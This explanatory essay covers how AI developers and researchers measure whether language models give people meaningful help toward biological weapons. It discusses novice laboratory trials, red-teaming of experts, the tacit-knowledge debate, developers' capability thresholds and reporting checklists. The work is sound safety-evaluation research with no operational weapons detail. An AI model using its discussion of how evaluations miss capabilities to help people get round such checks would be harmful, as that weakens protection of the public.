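Records of what participants asked the models suggest that the models helped more with growing cells than with joining DNA. Participants got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. To join the DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular pieces and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but requested the correct ones no more often.

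This resembles the example of a model with knowledge of the steps but poor judgement. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) and the two tasks differed in many ways besides level. A wrong DNA sequence may also reflect poor analysis more than a poor choice of procedure.

Low completion rates made the main comparison imprecise. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and they estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On partial progress, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. In a later analysis of all five tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4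 times, though the results were also consistent with no effect.

Still, the trial rules out anything like the 36-fold improvement in the example. Poor manual skill alone would not explain the difference in the example, because a lack of skill that the model can't fix reduces the chance of success by the same factor with and without the model. If the novice had a 0.3 chance of handling the materials well in both cases, the chance of success would be 0.0009 without the model and 0.0324 with it, which is still a 36-fold improvement.

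A more likely explanation is that the internet already supplied many of the steps. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If a novice with the internet already has a 0.8 chance of getting the steps right, a model that raises this to 0.9 increases their chance of success by only an eighth. Bad recommendations would have made the models even less useful, especially if novices couldn't recognise them. In the cell-growing task, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed.

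The two trials are compatible because one tested answers that a novice could take from the model and submit, while the other required novices to act on the model's advice and find out for themselves if it was wrong. Both used models from 2025, so neither gives a good estimate of what the strongest models in late 2026 would do.

### Evidence about experts

Neither trial measured uplift for experts. In the computer-based study, experts provided comparison scores but did not use models. Developers learn about expert uplift mainly from red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities.

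*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes such exercises in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The emerging view was that the model multiplied researchers' efforts but could not produce truly novel insights. Anthropic also said it could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. These findings are compatible because a model that cannot produce truly novel insights can still help people who have their own ideas.

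However, red-teaming usually can't measure uplift because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, red-team reports rarely include a comparison with what people could do using ordinary tools. An expert who finds a model useful might have finished the same work without it a few hours later. To have a 95% chance of detecting the experienced person's rise from 0.486 to 0.729, evaluators would need a control group and about 80 people in each group (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). Some earlier uplift studies had as few as eight participants.

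Using a model can also hurt an expert's performance. Suppose the experienced person in the example accepts all the model's steps but also wrongly defers to it on a quarter of choices and a quarter of supervisory decisions. Their ability falls to 0.775 at choice and 0.75 at supervision, and their chance of success is 0.52, hardly better than without the model. In the computer-based trial, novices who deferred more tended to do better. Deferring could hurt someone whose judgement is better than the model's, so researchers can't estimate expert uplift by scaling novices' results up or down.

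### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The rate of false alarms from a test of whether a model knows the steps of a task depends partly on whether people can learn the work from words. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge as one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. On this view, a beginner with perfect instructions would still fail, because instructions leave out what a mentor would demonstrate.

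Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree, warning that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may give a false sense of security. They use the case of an extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses, and past efforts to write down difficult laboratory procedures, to identify what makes such projects succeed. They argue that language models can describe this in words, and report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for a sensitive laboratory task.

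One person's success proves that the barrier is not absolute, but it is weak evidence of how many similar people would fail. Accurate guidance is also only premise 1 of the false-alarm argument. Hong and colleagues gave novices newer models than these, and 95% of the novices did not complete the core workflow.

The same trial also gives Brent and McKelvey some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it in a few weeks without one. Videos and practice may have replaced much of a mentor's teaching.

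The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the threat model is a single determined person with a year to spare, the main question is whether success is possible, and a historical case is relevant evidence. If the concern is how many more people could succeed, the completion rate of ordinary novices is more informative, although paid volunteers working for eight weeks may be less persistent than the people in the threat model.

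A trial could separate manual know-how from judgement by having different people plan and carry out an experiment. Novices using AI models would plan a harmless experiment, and experienced technicians would carry it out. The technicians would have to report any faults they noticed in the plan without correcting them, or they would be supplying supervisory judgement as well as manual skill. Other novices would carry out an expert's plan. If the technicians succeeded with the novices' plans while the novices failed with the expert's, manual skill would be the main obstacle. If the reverse happened, the main obstacle would be planning. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two novice trials, points out that researchers have hardly explored what happens when trained staff or automated laboratories carry out a novice's AI-assisted plan.

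### The users in developers' thresholds

A capability threshold usually describes a person or group that the model must not help too much. That description implies which levels of work an evaluation should test.

| Threshold | User | Help that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Steps, choice and supervision |
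| OpenAI, "High" for biology and chemistry | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Steps, choice and supervision |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "a well-resourced team" without a world-leading specialist | Mainly judgement that few people have |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | "low to medium resourced actors" | Unclear, because resources are not skills |

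The Anthropic entries come from version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether the model can "significantly help" the people described, and for novel ones, whether it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, so testing whether the model can explain routine techniques would provide almost no evidence about whether it meets this threshold.

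OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's thresholds. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "High" threshold as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021, before today's AI assistants existed. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A trial that gives the control group last year's model can't be used to judge either threshold, because it would measure only the improvement since last year. The internet-only groups in the two novice trials come closer to OpenAI's baseline.

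Taken literally, these thresholds leave a gap. A model that knows steps but judges badly would raise the experienced person's chance of success from 48.6% to 72.9% while leaving the novice's below 1%. The model would not meet the novice thresholds, or Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if the weapon was already known. The gap matters less once a model has crossed a novice threshold, because the resulting safeguards restrict most experienced users too.

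A small change in wording can also change the level that evaluators should test. According to Zhang, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy (April 2026) gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of a user. Such a team already has experts, so extra labour might be enough for it. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The current version describes a team that lacks the rarest experts, so judgement matters more.

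Many policies are vaguer. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' policies and found that Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe a user. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms. He argues that evaluators can't check whether a test is realistic unless they know whose circumstances it should match. For example, taking the best of 100 attempts may be a fair measure for a user with time and money, while the best of five would suit a user with little of either.

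Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" also leave the required amount of help unspecified. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve developers scored below 25% for how well they define the risk they will tolerate. Righetti's threshold of a ten-percentage-point improvement among STEM graduates is much easier to test because it specifies the users, the task and the size of the improvement.

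### What a report has to state

Readers can check whether a test matches its threshold only if the developer publishes enough about both. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose creators consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere, has a checklist for this purpose. Among other things, it asks developers to state:

- the capability and threat model that the test concerns
- which results would show that a capability of concern is present or absent
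- a sample question and answer
- which version of the model they tested, and with which safeguards
- who provided the human scores, and how the conditions differed from the model's
- what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance

The checklist has no line for the level of work. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can help new technicians measure protein, and decides that they are weakest at choosing an assay and recognising bad readings. It writes 60 questions and reports a score of 75%. If 40 of the questions test steps and the other 20 test those two skills, the model could have got all 40 right and only five of the 20. A reader who saw only the total would think the model was good at the work, even though it had scored 25% on the skills the technicians most need help with.

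One extra line in the report would prevent this: "40 task-level questions (100% correct) and 20 on higher-order judgement (25% correct)". Developers should also report how well raters agreed on the labels, and how many questions in each group have published answers. An attacker would learn very little from these numbers, so developers can publish them even when the questions are secret. When details are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that an independent body inspect them and provide a statement for the report.

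The standard covers how well developers report a test, not how good the test is. A developer could complete every line and still have tested the wrong level, but readers could then notice the mistake. They could also see whether the developer had decided in advance what score would be worrying, or had explained the score away afterwards.

### Harder tests, cost and delay

As models pass the simpler tests, evaluators can make tests harder and more realistic. The best argument for this is that a realistic task combines all the levels, so evaluators don't have to guess which one matters. The gap between models' benchmark scores and the results of the laboratory trial supports this argument.

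Evaluators who make a test harder by asking about more obscure steps are still testing task-level knowledge. They would lower every model's score without learning anything more about novices, who would be stuck for other reasons.

Realistic trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large trials take months, while developers improve models from week to week. A company would have to either wait for a trial of every version and release very little, or rely on results for an older model.

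The number of people a trial needs depends on the smallest effect that would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. They suggest a trial with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest ratio of concern, such as five. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a trial would need about 45 people per group to detect a fivefold improvement this reliably, and about 440 per group to detect a doubling.

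A limit set at a fivefold increase in the chance of success would suit novices but not experts. Someone who already succeeds more than 20% of the time cannot become five times as likely to succeed, because their chance of success would exceed 100%. The experienced person in the example could not much more than double their chance, however good the model. For such users, evaluators should set the limit in percentage points.

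Ratios are also unstable when the control group rarely succeeds. If nobody in the control group succeeds and someone with the model does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But zero successes in a control group of 20 people is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. Evaluators should check the size of the control group before they act on an infinite ratio.

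Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm, so evaluators should design trials mainly to avoid misses. False alarms also do harm, because unnecessary safeguards block legitimate researchers. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, a slow trial need not leave the public exposed, because the developer can turn on strong safeguards first and relax them if the trial finds little uplift. This doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and the developer can't take back, so waiting months for a trial is easier to justify for them.

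To reduce the number of trials, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. There are too few large trials to fit such a formula well. The formula would also fail if all the benchmarks tested only steps, because a new model could improve greatly at judgement without changing the prediction. Evaluators would need short tests at every level to run on each new version, and the results could help them choose which trial to repeat. A jump in supervisory scores would be a reason to repeat the trial with novices, and a jump in knowledge of obscure steps a reason to run one with experienced people.
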